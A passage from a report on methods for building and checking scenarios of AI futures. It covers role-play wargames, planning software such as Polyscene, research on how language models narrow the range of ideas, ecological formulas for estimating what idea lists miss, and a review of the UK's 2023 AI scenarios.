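| Players race in Intelligence Rising | A shortage of talent, meant to create competition | The decision to continue after earlier advances had proved dangerous |
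| The response depends on the attacker in Robot Insurgency | An attack that nobody can attribute | The discovery that their preferred responses conflict |
| Job losses overwhelm safety nets in RAND's 26 games | An economy that AI is disrupting | The judgement that existing programmes would not cope |

Avin and colleagues acknowledge that rapid progress is an assumption and remind players of it in every debrief. They also point out that their game is about powerful people. It may therefore miss developments that start with voters, workers or small organisations.

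The best evidence that role-play can widen the range of futures considered comes from the early, less structured games, in which players could choose their own roles and try anything. Together, these games covered at least 21 topics, including religion, new social movements and the environment, and a single game often touched on five or more. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent and a public that was mostly content, partly because of a universal basic income. In that game, China was preparing to build a small city on Mars, and sources in the story disagreed about whether a newly developed AGI was safe.

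These games produced such varied stories that the designers struggled to find patterns. The structured version made patterns easier to see by limiting what could happen, although some players still invented products and organisations that the rules did not cover. Designers therefore have to choose between exploring more futures and being able to compare the results.

Avin and colleagues suggest that about one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thinks the real actor would have only a 10 percent chance of doing. This encourages unusual events without making the whole game absurd. If players always chose the most likely action, they would never produce the surprises that occur in reality.

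But the designers did not compare their games with lists written by people working separately, so these results don't show whether an afternoon of play produces more possibilities than an afternoon of silent writing. Play also takes much more work to organise.

Repeated endings are also hard to interpret. Participants in the *AGI × Animals Wargame*, which explored what advanced AI might mean for animals, noticed that both runs ended with the United States and China in escalating conflict and animal welfare forgotten. This may be a likely future, or the game may push players towards it. Organisers could find out more by changing the facilitator and the starting conditions. If the ministry played one game that began with AI progress stalling and another with powerful models open to everyone, and both still ended in conflict, the result would depend less on one designer's assumptions.

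### Role-play as a forecasting method

Role-play has a better record as a forecasting method in some conflicts. Avin and colleagues summarise research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong, who asked people to predict the decisions of parties to real conflicts. Both experts and novices did very badly when told only to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups whose members took on the roles and interacted with each other reached the same decisions as the real parties much more often.

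This is probably because one person cannot keep track of how several opponents will react to each other. A ministry that wants to know how a supplier, its home government and a rival state would behave in a dispute over AI exports therefore has good reason to let three people argue the dispute, each playing one party.

The evidence supports much less confidence in a game that covers ten years. The conflicts in these studies ended in decisions that researchers could compare with the players' choices. In Intelligence Rising, each decision changes the situation players face next, and the facilitator must also invent future technologies. Players may not know their roles well either. Avin and colleagues found that many had some idea of what a US president cares about but much less idea of what the head of an AI lab cares about.

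Roles also affect how people interpret facts. In two earlier experiments that Avin and colleagues describe, people given the same information judged it differently depending on the role they had to play. This effect may be realistic, since officials and executives have similar biases, but it makes a player's opinion during a game poor evidence of what that player really expects.

Role-playing games need different designs for forecasting and for finding new possibilities. If role-play is accurate, repeated games with the same starting scenario should mostly produce the likely decisions. To widen the range of futures considered, a planner has to change the starting scenario or ask players to explore choices they would normally reject.

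### The case against rehearsing catastrophes

Sean Lawson, a critic of alarmist cybersecurity policy, thinks exercises about AI disasters repeat a mistake from the 1990s. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responds to an October report by the news site Axios that AI companies expected a major attack, most likely a cyberattack, within 6 to 12 months. According to Axios, the companies were rehearsing for the aftermath and hurrying to educate members of Congress.

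Lawson argues that such exercises follow a familiar script in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only a disaster, or enough fear of one, will make Washington act. He says journalists then treat the exercise itself as evidence of danger, because serious people are worried. He compares company exercises to marketing, because a company uses them to tell politicians a story it wants them to hear.

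RAND used the "day after" format in cybersecurity exercises in the 1990s. Lawson describes a 1996 study with a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later, the United States was at war with Iran, and he considers cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far.

Lawson mainly criticises the companies, but parts of his criticism apply to RAND's current games. Smith and colleagues say the older method inspired them. In two of the four Robot Insurgency games, players discussed how the public would react, and in the first turn they concentrated on preventing panic, which reflects one of the assumptions Lawson criticises.

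RAND defends its games by saying they are not predictions. Girven, who works on them, says the goal is to prepare for a crisis by identifying the decisions, capabilities and plans it might require. Smith and colleagues add that governments are unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through laws passed in advance, because nobody knows what form its effects will take. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want officials to practise for them. Lawson himself accepts that contingency planning is important and that some researchers are making wargames more systematic.

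This defence answers the charge of bad prediction but not the problem of selection, because an exercise draws attention and money towards the danger it depicts even if nobody claims that the danger is likely. On the other hand, Lawson's Iranian example is a single case, and it does not show that cyberattacks will remain ineffective when AI carries them out.

Some measures players proposed would be useful even if the script were wrong. In Robot Insurgency, for example, they wanted stronger defences for critical infrastructure whoever the attacker was. Shutdown switches for robots and vehicles are harder to justify in this way, and players in two of the games raised concerns about security and civil rights.

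Organisers could test such measures by changing the second turn. After the same apparent attack in Los Angeles, the players might learn that a faulty software update caused the deaths. A group that had already disconnected hospitals or threatened China would then have to deal with the consequences of a false alarm.

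## Generating scenarios with planning software and language models

Planning software can search every course of events that a set of written rules allows, whereas a tabletop exercise follows one course at a time and relies on a facilitator to decide what each move leads to.

### How Polyscene builds a scenario

Polyscene, which Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, is a program of this kind. An analyst describes the world as a list of facts, such as whether two countries are at war, and records which are true at the start. The analyst then writes the actions each actor can take. Every action has preconditions (facts that must be true before the actor can take it) and effects (the facts it changes). Some events, such as a drought, have no actor. The analyst also sets a budget, the maximum number of events in a story.

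Planning software normally searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal, such as a robot's route to a shelf. In Polyscene, the analyst chooses a few facts as drivers instead of setting a goal, and each combination of the drivers' final values counts as one outcome. The program returns one story for every outcome it can reach within the budget.

Abdelwahed and colleagues demonstrate this on a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972, with five possible events. War can break out between Egypt and Israel. The United States can then resupply Israel, and if the oil exporters are still united, they can respond with an embargo. The exporters can also split, after which the American economy can grow. The drivers are whether the exporters are united and whether there is a war.

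With a limit of three events, 14 stories are possible, including one in which nothing happens. The program discards ten because they contain a war or a split that no later action depends on. It discards two more because they leave America's ability to buy oil unchanged, so they would not matter to an oil company. In one of the two remaining stories, war leads to resupply and then an embargo. In the other, the exporters split and the economy grows.

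Other rules require that an outcome differ from the one the organisation expects and that actors have a reason for what they do. An action must serve its actor's aims, respond to another actor's action, or prepare for a later action that does either.

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances select end states, whereas Polyscene also shows how the world could reach them. Polyscene does not rank its stories, so a familiar future has no advantage over a strange one that follows the same rules. An earlier IBM program, the Scenario Planning Advisor, favoured sequences that analysts considered likely and then grouped similar ones into scenarios.

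### What counts as a hit

The larger of two tests covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair could end at war or at peace, so there were 32,768 possible outcomes. The model had 65 types of action based on a standard catalogue of political events, and a script set the starting relations largely from the previous week's news. When limited to five events, Polyscene reached eight outcomes.

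Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States went to war both in at least one of the eight stories and in reality. Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States, fought only in the stories. The other ten pairs of countries did not fight in either.

The starting relations explain much of this result. They classed three pairs as hostile and four as tense, and all three wars were among those seven pairs. Five pairs chosen at random from the seven would include all three wars 29 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for five chosen at random from all the pairs.

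The result is weaker still if an outcome has to match all 15 pairs at once. Only one of the eight outcomes, with Russia and Ukraine at war and every other pair at peace, ever did. Russia and Ukraine were at war continuously from February 2022, so two wars were under way when Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in 2024, and none of the eight outcomes contained that combination. A budget of seven events reached 11 outcomes, including one that combined the Russia–Ukraine war with a war between Iran and the United States.

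A bigger budget produces more hits partly because it produces a longer list. A list of all 32,768 outcomes would include whatever happened, but nobody could plan with it. A fair score should therefore report both the share of real events that the set included and the share of listed outcomes that came true, and compare them with the results of a simple rule, such as choosing the most hostile pairs.

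The program can also reach a correct outcome through an implausible story. In the story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help, even though Iran starts out hostile to Ukraine in the model. The program keeps the first story it finds for each outcome, which may not be the most believable. Abdelwahed and colleagues made the comparison with hindsight and present it as an illustration rather than a separate test.

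### Events the model cannot produce

The other test concerned businesses that depend on the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore or the Strait of Hormuz. Its drivers were whether the route was closed, whether shipping lines had diverted and whether the business had stopped production. Polyscene found the same three outcomes for every route: closure, diversion, or both. Abdelwahed and colleagues excluded one of the 12 results from the count, the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, because they had used it to set a threshold, and three of the other 11 happened.

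None of the stories included a production stop, which is what a manufacturer would most want to know about. In January 2024, after attacks on ships in the Red Sea led container lines to sail around Africa, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin all halted production at European plants. In the model, a stop required a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. Those six events already exceeded the budget of five. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a larger budget could reach a stop, but the Suez set still had only three outcomes with seven events.

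The miss occurred partly because the model counts a late delivery as one event however late it is, so one very long delay could not use up a factory's stock.

The Panama set correctly included a diversion, but the cause in the story was a blocked canal, when the real cause was drought. Ships in the story also went around the tip of South America, while the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail. The model had no action for using a railway, so it could not have produced that response with any budget.

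As in scenario discovery, people must think of the possible events before a program can search them. Abdelwahed and colleagues could start from an existing catalogue for political conflict, but for shipping they had to assemble 17 types of action from several sources. A team working on AI would probably have to do the same.

### Language models in scenario work

Language models have learned from text on many subjects, so they do not need a hand-written list of actions. Scenario planners can ask them to list drivers, check combinations for consistency, draft stories or play roles.

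Abdelwahed and colleagues report that Ferrer i Picó and colleagues used generative AI to draft scenarios in a participatory foresight exercise. They also cite evidence that stories written by language models read smoothly but often contain contradictions. They describe how Christopher Davis identified drivers by using language-processing software to extract a map of connected factors from documents. Such a map can include only factors that somebody has already written about.

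Language models can also help people organise a long list. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, had Claude sort product ideas into 21 categories. The researchers then noticed that some categories overlapped and others combined different things, and revised the list to 28.

Mistakes would do more damage in a consistency check, because rejecting one pair of states removes every scenario that contains that pair. It would be safer to have a language model suggest actions and possible contradictions, people decide which to accept, and a program like Polyscene check the sequences.

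Role-play takes much less effort when a language model plays every actor, so a team could run a game hundreds of times. But one model would then make the decisions of the American president, the Chinese president and the head of the AI company, and these might be more alike than the decisions of three people. The same problem could affect lists of drivers and story drafts.

### Better ideas and narrower pools

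The best-known evidence that language models make ideas more alike comes from experiments by Lee and Chung, who randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Each person submitted one idea, and those who used ChatGPT had better ideas on average. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed the data to see how much the ideas differed.

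In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94 percent of the ideas from ChatGPT users had overlapping concepts, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas from people without AI were all unique. Across five experiments, the ChatGPT ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* adds that participants often typed similar prompts, so the software may not have caused all the similarity.

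In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) compared ChatGPT with a deck of cards that prompts people to think differently. Each ChatGPT user's own list was about as varied as a card user's, but the lists of different ChatGPT users resembled each other more, which users could not see by looking only at their own work.

*The paradox of creativity in generative AI* reports that ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more categories, than people did on a problem-solving task. One list from a language model can be broader than one person's, even though a hundred lists from the model cover less than lists from a hundred people.

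*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI ideas for products that students might buy. The AI ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth for customers' willingness to buy them, but they were less diverse as a set. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the ideas are for. A company looking for one successful product can discard the rest, but a planner who wants to cover a range of futures loses coverage whenever two ideas are the same.

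### How alike the answers are

Most of these studies asked older models about products. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested a wider range of tasks. They took 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and had each of 25 models answer every question 50 times. Software then scored how similar each pair of answers was, with 1 meaning identical.

In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave an identical motto for a social media page about success. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

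Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same question share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ, as when one calls time a river and another calls it a thief. Comparing them with answers to unrelated questions, which have a similarity of about 0.1, therefore makes 0.8 look more extreme than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8.

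Their criticism reduces the effect but does not remove it. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5 percent of the answers about time still mentioned a river. The rest included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was an extreme example, as it was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

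People might mention rivers just as often, and neither study measured how often they do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected most submissions came from language models.

Deng and colleagues compared ideas from people and GPT-4o by counting kinds of idea instead of scoring the similarity of texts, because similarity scores can reflect wording more than content. Similarity software gave only 0.37 to two people's nearly identical suggestions about eating fruit, but 0.71 to a language model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope, which the model had described in similar words. They asked 99 people for ten fitness products each and ran 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o. They assigned each idea one category for its area of fitness, one for the need it met and one for the form of the product. In some sessions, they told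 the model to answer as a particular person, or persona.

| Source of ideas | Categories covered, out of 28 | Different combinations of categories |
|---|---|---|
| 99 people | 28 | 208 |
| 99 sessions without a persona | 23 | 89 |
| 99 sessions, each as a different fitness entrepreneur | 27 | 164 |
| 99 sessions, each as a different ordinary person | 27 | 208 |

Without personas, the sessions covered most of the categories but fewer than half as many combinations as people did. This matters for scenarios because a set can mention every important factor yet combine them in only a few ways.

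Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Terwiesch and colleagues found that more recent models produced more diverse ideas, though still fewer kinds than people did. Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.6 and looked at the first idea from each session. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, GPT-4o's covered 8.7 and GPT-5.6's only 4.2. A single idea has three categories, so the ten GPT-5.6 sessions had started with almost the same idea. Both findings can be true, because a model may produce varied ideas within a long list and still begin every list in the same way.

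### Remedies

Telling the model to answer as someone else was a very effective remedy. Deng and colleagues drew ordinary personas at random from a collection of more than 200,000 invented people, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. These personas did better than famous entrepreneurs, probably because people often write about the entrepreneurs together, but their advantage was smaller with GPT-5.6. A team working on AI futures could ask for the concerns of a port worker or a rural pharmacist, though the answers would reflect what the model associates with such people rather than what they know.

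The ordinary personas matched the human total of 208 combinations, but they may not have found the same ones. Terwiesch and colleagues report that as they increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, coverage kept rising and nearly reached the human level, but some areas that people had explored remained hard for AI to reach.

One drawback of personas is that the model keeps returning to the interests of the person it is playing, which resembles fixation in people. Deng and colleagues reduced this fixation by asking for short titles, then for changes that made the titles more different, and only then for full descriptions. When they combined this procedure with ordinary personas, the model produced more diverse ideas than people did.

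In an older test, *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) found a smaller benefit from a similar procedure used alone. It estimated that the procedure enlarged the pool of ideas a model could draw on from about 3,700 to 4,700. The advantage disappeared after 750 to 800 ideas, as the model began to run out of new ones.

Showing a language model its earlier answers is a less certain remedy, because they help it avoid repeating itself but can also keep it on the same subject. The experiment by Deng and colleagues included the model's earlier ideas in every session, so there was no comparison without them. When the model was given no personas, it added new categories at almost exactly the same rate as people, about one per idea out of a possible three.

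A team can also ask a model for unusual answers. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to think of the metaphor most language models would choose and then pick a different approach. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about a third. But the number of different ideas did not rise reliably, so most of the extra variety may have been in the wording.

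Verbalized sampling means asking a language model for several answers at once, each with a probability, instead of asking for one answer many times. Suppose the officials want a cause for a slowdown in AI progress. If they ask for one cause in each of 50 sessions, 40 of the answers may be a shortage of electricity. They could instead ask for 20 causes with probabilities and use a random number generator to choose among them, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes.

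The method makes sense because, according to research summarised in *Sample What You Say* (2026), models can often describe a range of answers that they fail to produce when asked for one at a time. In one prompt from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model is told that it gave the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs.

Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possibilities with the plain request and 87 percent with probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, at 94 percent against 92. Planners should therefore ask for a long list, and they have no reason to treat the attached percentages as forecasts.

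Using several companies' models also helps, but only somewhat. Terwiesch and colleagues found that pooling ideas from different vendors' models increased diversity. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still converged on similar solutions, mostly digital ones. If five models learned from much of the same text, consulting them is not equivalent to consulting five independent experts.

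The remaining remedy is for people to write down their own ideas before they see any AI output. Meincke recommends this but doesn't report testing it. There is indirect support from the experiment in which four printed examples made students miss more of their own objectives. Terwiesch and colleagues also had particular success when people identified unmet needs and AI then proposed solutions, which suggests that people can widen the search by choosing where it starts.

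The ministry officials could therefore finish their own list of drivers first, then run 50 sessions on models from three companies, giving each session a different ordinary persona and asking only for short titles. Ideas that appear in most sessions are probably on the officials' list already. Those that appear only once deserve a closer look, though many will be useless.

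## Estimating what a list of scenarios leaves out

A planner who has collected ideas from people and software still needs to know how much is missing. People who are shown the list and asked tend to underestimate the gap badly.

### A fault tree with missing branches

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment on this that they had published in 1978. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts what can go wrong with a system into branches, to show why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

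Two other groups of students each saw a tree with only three of the named branches. One group's tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief, and the other's lacked the battery, fuel and other engine problems. Both trees kept the branch for all other problems, and the instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 failures out of 100 under "all other problems" and a combined 39 under the starting system, ignition and mischief. The group whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems". They put only about double the original 7.8 there, so they accounted for roughly a fifth of the missing 39 and assigned the rest to the branches they could see.

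A second experiment repeated this result and also found that people who saw an incomplete tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error but still didn't adjust fully.

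Slovic and colleagues explain the error by availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two other possible explanations are that people are unsure which branch a problem belongs to, or that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three and concluded that availability is a broad threat to such estimates and that unclear categories sometimes make the problem worse.

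If a planner adds "something else" to a list of AI futures and asks colleagues for its probability, their estimate will therefore probably be too low. Multiplying the estimate by a fixed number to correct it would be unwise, because nobody has shown that the error is the same size for AI as for cars.

People are also overconfident about ranges, which matters when planners choose the ends of a scale for an uncertainty. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues summarise, people gave upper and lower limits that they thought had a 98 percent chance of containing the true value, but it fell outside those limits 20 to 50 percent of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the correct height, and none of the ranges did.

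### What repeated ideas reveal

Better evidence comes from how often people working separately name the same idea. If twenty people each send in five ideas and most are repeats, a twenty-first person will probably add little, but if all 100 ideas are different, there must be many more that nobody named.

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, compare estimating how many ideas a list leaves out to catching fish in a lake and putting each one back. The more often the same fish turn up, the smaller the population is likely to be. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture.

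Kornish and Ulrich applied it to 1,368 ideas from students on courses in innovation and product development. About half of the students were mid-career professionals. They worked separately and typically contributed five ideas each. The ideas formed five data sets, two of them on the same subject. Raters read overlapping lists of about 75 ideas and grouped those that were similar and those that were essentially identical. Two ideas counted as the same if at least 70 percent of the raters who saw both called them identical.

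The calculation assumes that there are T possible ideas and that people are equally likely to think of each. A collection of N ideas should then contain about T × (1 − e^(−N/T)) distinct ones. Kornish and Ulrich knew N and the number of distinct ideas, so they could solve for T. They repeated the calculation for broad kinds of idea, such as products for travel.

| Subject | Ideas collected | Distinct ideas | Estimated total of distinct ideas | Kinds of idea found | Estimated total of kinds |
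|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 220 | 2,165 | 69 | 82 |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 2,735 | 84 | 100 |
| Products for students, 2008 | 290 | 271 | 2,115 | 88 | 103 |
| Products for students, 2009 | 286 | 267 | 2,056 | 98 | 112 |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 271 | 1,103 | 62 | 69 |

Few ideas were repeated, even in classroom technologies, the narrowest subject. By these estimates, each class had found 9 to 25 percent of the distinct ideas that similar people could produce, but 84 to 90 percent of the kinds of idea. A list's coverage therefore depends greatly on how finely one divides the ideas. A planner can usually accept missing most of the ways a model might escape from a laboratory, but missing a whole kind of future is more serious.

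The estimates are rough. For web-based products, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1,500 to 4,800 distinct ideas. The totals are also slightly too low because they assume that all ideas are equally likely. When Kornish and Ulrich let some ideas be more common than others, every estimate rose by 4 to 10 percent.

They also had other participants rate each idea, to test whether unusual ideas were better. None of the ten tests showed a significant advantage for unusual ideas. In five, ideas that resembled more of the others scored significantly higher, though the effect was small.

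This result is less useful to scenario planners than to companies. Many people may suggest similar products because many want them, but the number of people who have thought of a future doesn't make it more important to prepare for. The result is still a reason not to assume that an idea is good because only one person had it.

### Two formulas from ecology

Ecologists have formulas for estimating what a species count has missed, and these do not require every species to be equally common. Two of the formulas can be applied to a list of ideas using only a tally of how often people named each one. Let n be the number of submissions, f1 the number of ideas that came up exactly once, and f2 the number that came up exactly twice.

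The chance that the next submission will be new is about f1/n. If any given submission had arrived last, it would have been new only if nobody else had made it, which is true of f1 of the n submissions. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing and his fellow codebreaker I. J. Good.

The statistician Anne Chao published the other formula in 1984. It gives a lower bound on the total number of distinct ideas:

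observed ideas + f1² / (2 × f2)

Suppose that all ideas are equally easy to think of, and that each comes up λ times on average. If submissions are independent, the numbers of ideas that come up zero times, once and twice should be roughly in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. If f1 ideas came up once and f2 came up twice, the number that never came up is then about f1² / (2 × f2). This is a minimum, because the true number is larger if some ideas are harder to think of than others.

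Suppose the ministry asks 24 people in other organisations to name five developments each that could upset its AI strategy. It receives 120 submissions, which a coder sorts into 70 distinct ideas. Of these, 40 came up once, 15 came up twice and the other 15 came up at least three times.

The chance that the next submission will be new is about 40/120, or one third. The number of ideas that nobody named is at least 40² / (2 × 15), or about 53, so the total is at least 123. The ministry's list therefore covers at most 57 percent of the ideas, although about two thirds of further submissions would repeat an idea on it. The two figures differ because the missing ideas are mostly ones that few people think of.

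It is worth asking more people, because there is a one-in-three chance of something new. If the chance were one in thirty, the ministry would do better to ask a different kind of person or start combining the scenarios it has.

### How the estimates go wrong

Both formulas assume that submissions are independent. If all 24 people had just read *AI 2027*, many would name a race with China, and the extra repetition would make the list look more complete than it is. When people can see each other's ideas and avoid repeating them, the list looks less complete than it is. In a meeting where everyone adds only new ideas, nothing comes up twice, so the second formula would require dividing by zero.

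Planners should therefore count how many times each item appears across the separate lists before any discussion. When the six officials in the ministry each listed about seven drivers, the facilitator removed the duplicates to get a list of twenty. She should first have recorded how many officials named each driver, because she needed those counts to estimate what the list left out.

Asking each person for several ideas also breaks the assumption slightly, since people rarely repeat themselves. Kornish and Ulrich simulated this and found almost no effect with five ideas each, because a person would seldom repeat an idea in so few attempts even without avoiding repeats.

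Deciding what counts as the same idea causes more trouble. In the ministry's example, suppose a second coder thinks that ten of the ideas that came up once are five pairs of duplicates. The same submissions now contain 65 distinct ideas, of which 30 came up once and 20 twice. The chance of something new falls from 33 to 25 percent, and the minimum total falls from 123 to about 88.

The student data are just as sensitive. If Kornish and Ulrich had counted two classroom technologies as the same when only half of the raters called them identical, there would have been 216 distinct ideas instead of 271. Their formula would then give a total of about 400 instead of 1,100.

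Ideas with nothing in common can also end up in one group through a chain of similar pairs, where A is like B and B is like C. In one data set, such a chain linked a backpack with an umbrella to a sleeve for holding a coffee cup. Kornish and Ulrich avoided the problem by treating a group of ideas as one idea only if every pair in it matched. A team with less time could have two people sort the ideas separately, calculate an estimate from each sorting, and report both.

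No formula can correct for ideas that nobody in the sample could think of. Kornish and Ulrich point out that schoolchildren would produce a different set of ideas for surgical instruments than surgeons would. If the ministry asks only economists, the estimate of 123 covers only the developments that economists like them would name and excludes any that they would all miss.

Repeated ideas from a language model can make a list look more complete than it is. Ten sessions with GPT-5.6, for example, began with almost the same idea for a fitness product, though many others were possible.

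People may also be unable to imagine an event that has never happened to them. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, studied people living on flood plains and found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. If these people were asked to list possible floods, their answers might overlap so much that the list seemed nearly complete, even if it left out the flood that mattered most. Similarly, people listing possible AI accidents may not imagine any worse than the worst so far.

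### Checking the 2023 UK scenarios

Planners can also compare a set of scenarios with what later happens. In 2023, the Government Office for Science developed five scenarios for the world in 2030 from combinations of five uncertainties. It is too early to judge them fully, but three years of events allow an interim check.

The clearest mismatch is with the AI Disappoints scenario, in which progress is slower than many expected and investors look for the next big development. The Government Office for Science's 2026 report describes the opposite. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, the length of software tasks leading models could complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. AI has continued to improve since the report came out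 in June.

The other scenarios each match part of what has happened.

| 2023 scenario | What matches events | What does not match |
|---|---|---|
| AI "Wild West" | China leads in models that anyone can download | A few large companies still dominate the most advanced AI |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Hiring has slowed more in entry-level jobs and jobs exposed to AI | The leading systems are general, not narrow, and there is little firm evidence that AI caused the slowdown |
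| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Developers have released capable open models | The most capable systems are not open |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | General systems are spreading fast and becoming harder to evaluate | AI is still weak at some tasks |

The Government Office for Science expected the real future to contain elements of all its scenarios. Five varied scenarios will nearly always have something in common with what happens, so a partial match is weak evidence that the scenarios were good.

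A stricter check is to look at combinations. All five scenarios scored either 1 or 5 on the office's five-point scale for access, so none had a middle score to represent what happens in practice, where a few companies control the best systems while slightly weaker ones are widely available.

Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge was the only scenario in which people used AI very widely, and it scored 4 for safety. A judge who thinks safety methods have held up so far could call it a close match, but one who thinks they have fallen behind would find no scenario that combined very wide use with poor safety. Whether the set passes therefore depends partly on the judge's opinion of AI safety.

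The annex on updates in the 2026 report shows that the office has since filled this gap. Take-Off, the successor to Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, scores 1 for safety. However, the annex compares the old scenarios with the new ones, not with events. It gives an editorial reason for the change, which is that the new score reflects the scenario's themes more accurately.

Events seem to have had more influence on Slow Burn, the successor to AI Disappoints. According to the annex, AI is now unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. Slow Burn also scores higher for access than its predecessor, because open models would probably remain fairly easy to obtain.

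### Why one outcome is a weak test

A slowdown was a reasonable possibility in 2023, so including AI Disappoints was not a mistake. A set of scenarios that includes only what later happens has probably left out many other possible outcomes.

A scenario set's coverage depends on all the relevant possibilities, but only one of them happens. Suppose one set covers futures with a combined probability of 80 percent, another covers 50 percent, and their gaps are unrelated. The outcome then has a 40 percent chance of falling only in the better set and a 10 percent chance of falling only in the worse one. Otherwise, both sets include it or both miss it, and the outcome doesn't distinguish them. Across twenty separate exercises, the better method should succeed about 16 times and the worse one about 10, a large enough difference to notice.

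A good scenario can also lead people to prevent what it describes. If a department reads about a danger in one of the UK scenarios and averts it, anyone who compares the scenarios with events will count that one as wrong.

Finally, judges who know what happened may read the outcome into a vague sentence. Polyscene's test on wars was also done with hindsight and had a related weakness.

A better test would start from events instead of scenarios. Several people who have never seen the set would each list the most important developments in AI since 2023, and others would check how many of these appear in at least one scenario. This would produce many results instead of one, and the overlap between the lists would show whether the people who wrote them had left much out. As with Polyscene, the score should also include how much of the set did not happen.

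The introduction to the Government Office for Science's 2026 report names several major changes since 2023, which allow a rough check of the Office's 2023 scenarios. The changes include more autonomous AI, rapid growth in investment and use, China's lead in open models, and a shift in American policy from safety towards growth. The short summaries of the 2023 scenarios include highly general systems that spread quickly, and authoritarian states that own and run AI. But in the only summary that mentions investors, they lose interest, and none mentions a change in American policy.

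That last omission affects the advice that came with the scenarios. The 2023 report listed stronger international collaboration among its "low regret" options, those that should help in many futures. In 2025 the United States and Britain both declined to sign the joint principles of a global AI summit. All five scenarios had low or middling cooperation, so officials had some warning that collaboration would be difficult, but not that their own government would be among those to refuse.

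## How scenarios affect probability judgements and decisions

When planners add a missing future to a scenario set, readers tend to judge it more likely. The scenario supplies causes, people and dates, and an event is easier to believe once readers can picture how it would happen. This helps if they had wrongly ignored the event, but it can also lead them to give it too much weight.

### Why detail makes a story believable

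Every detail a writer adds to a scenario is another thing that could be wrong. If a scenario has a 17 percent chance of happening, adding a development with a 90 percent chance lowers that to about 15 percent, however natural the addition sounds.

The probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one, because every future that contains both also contains each of them. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied how people break this rule. Judging the combination more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

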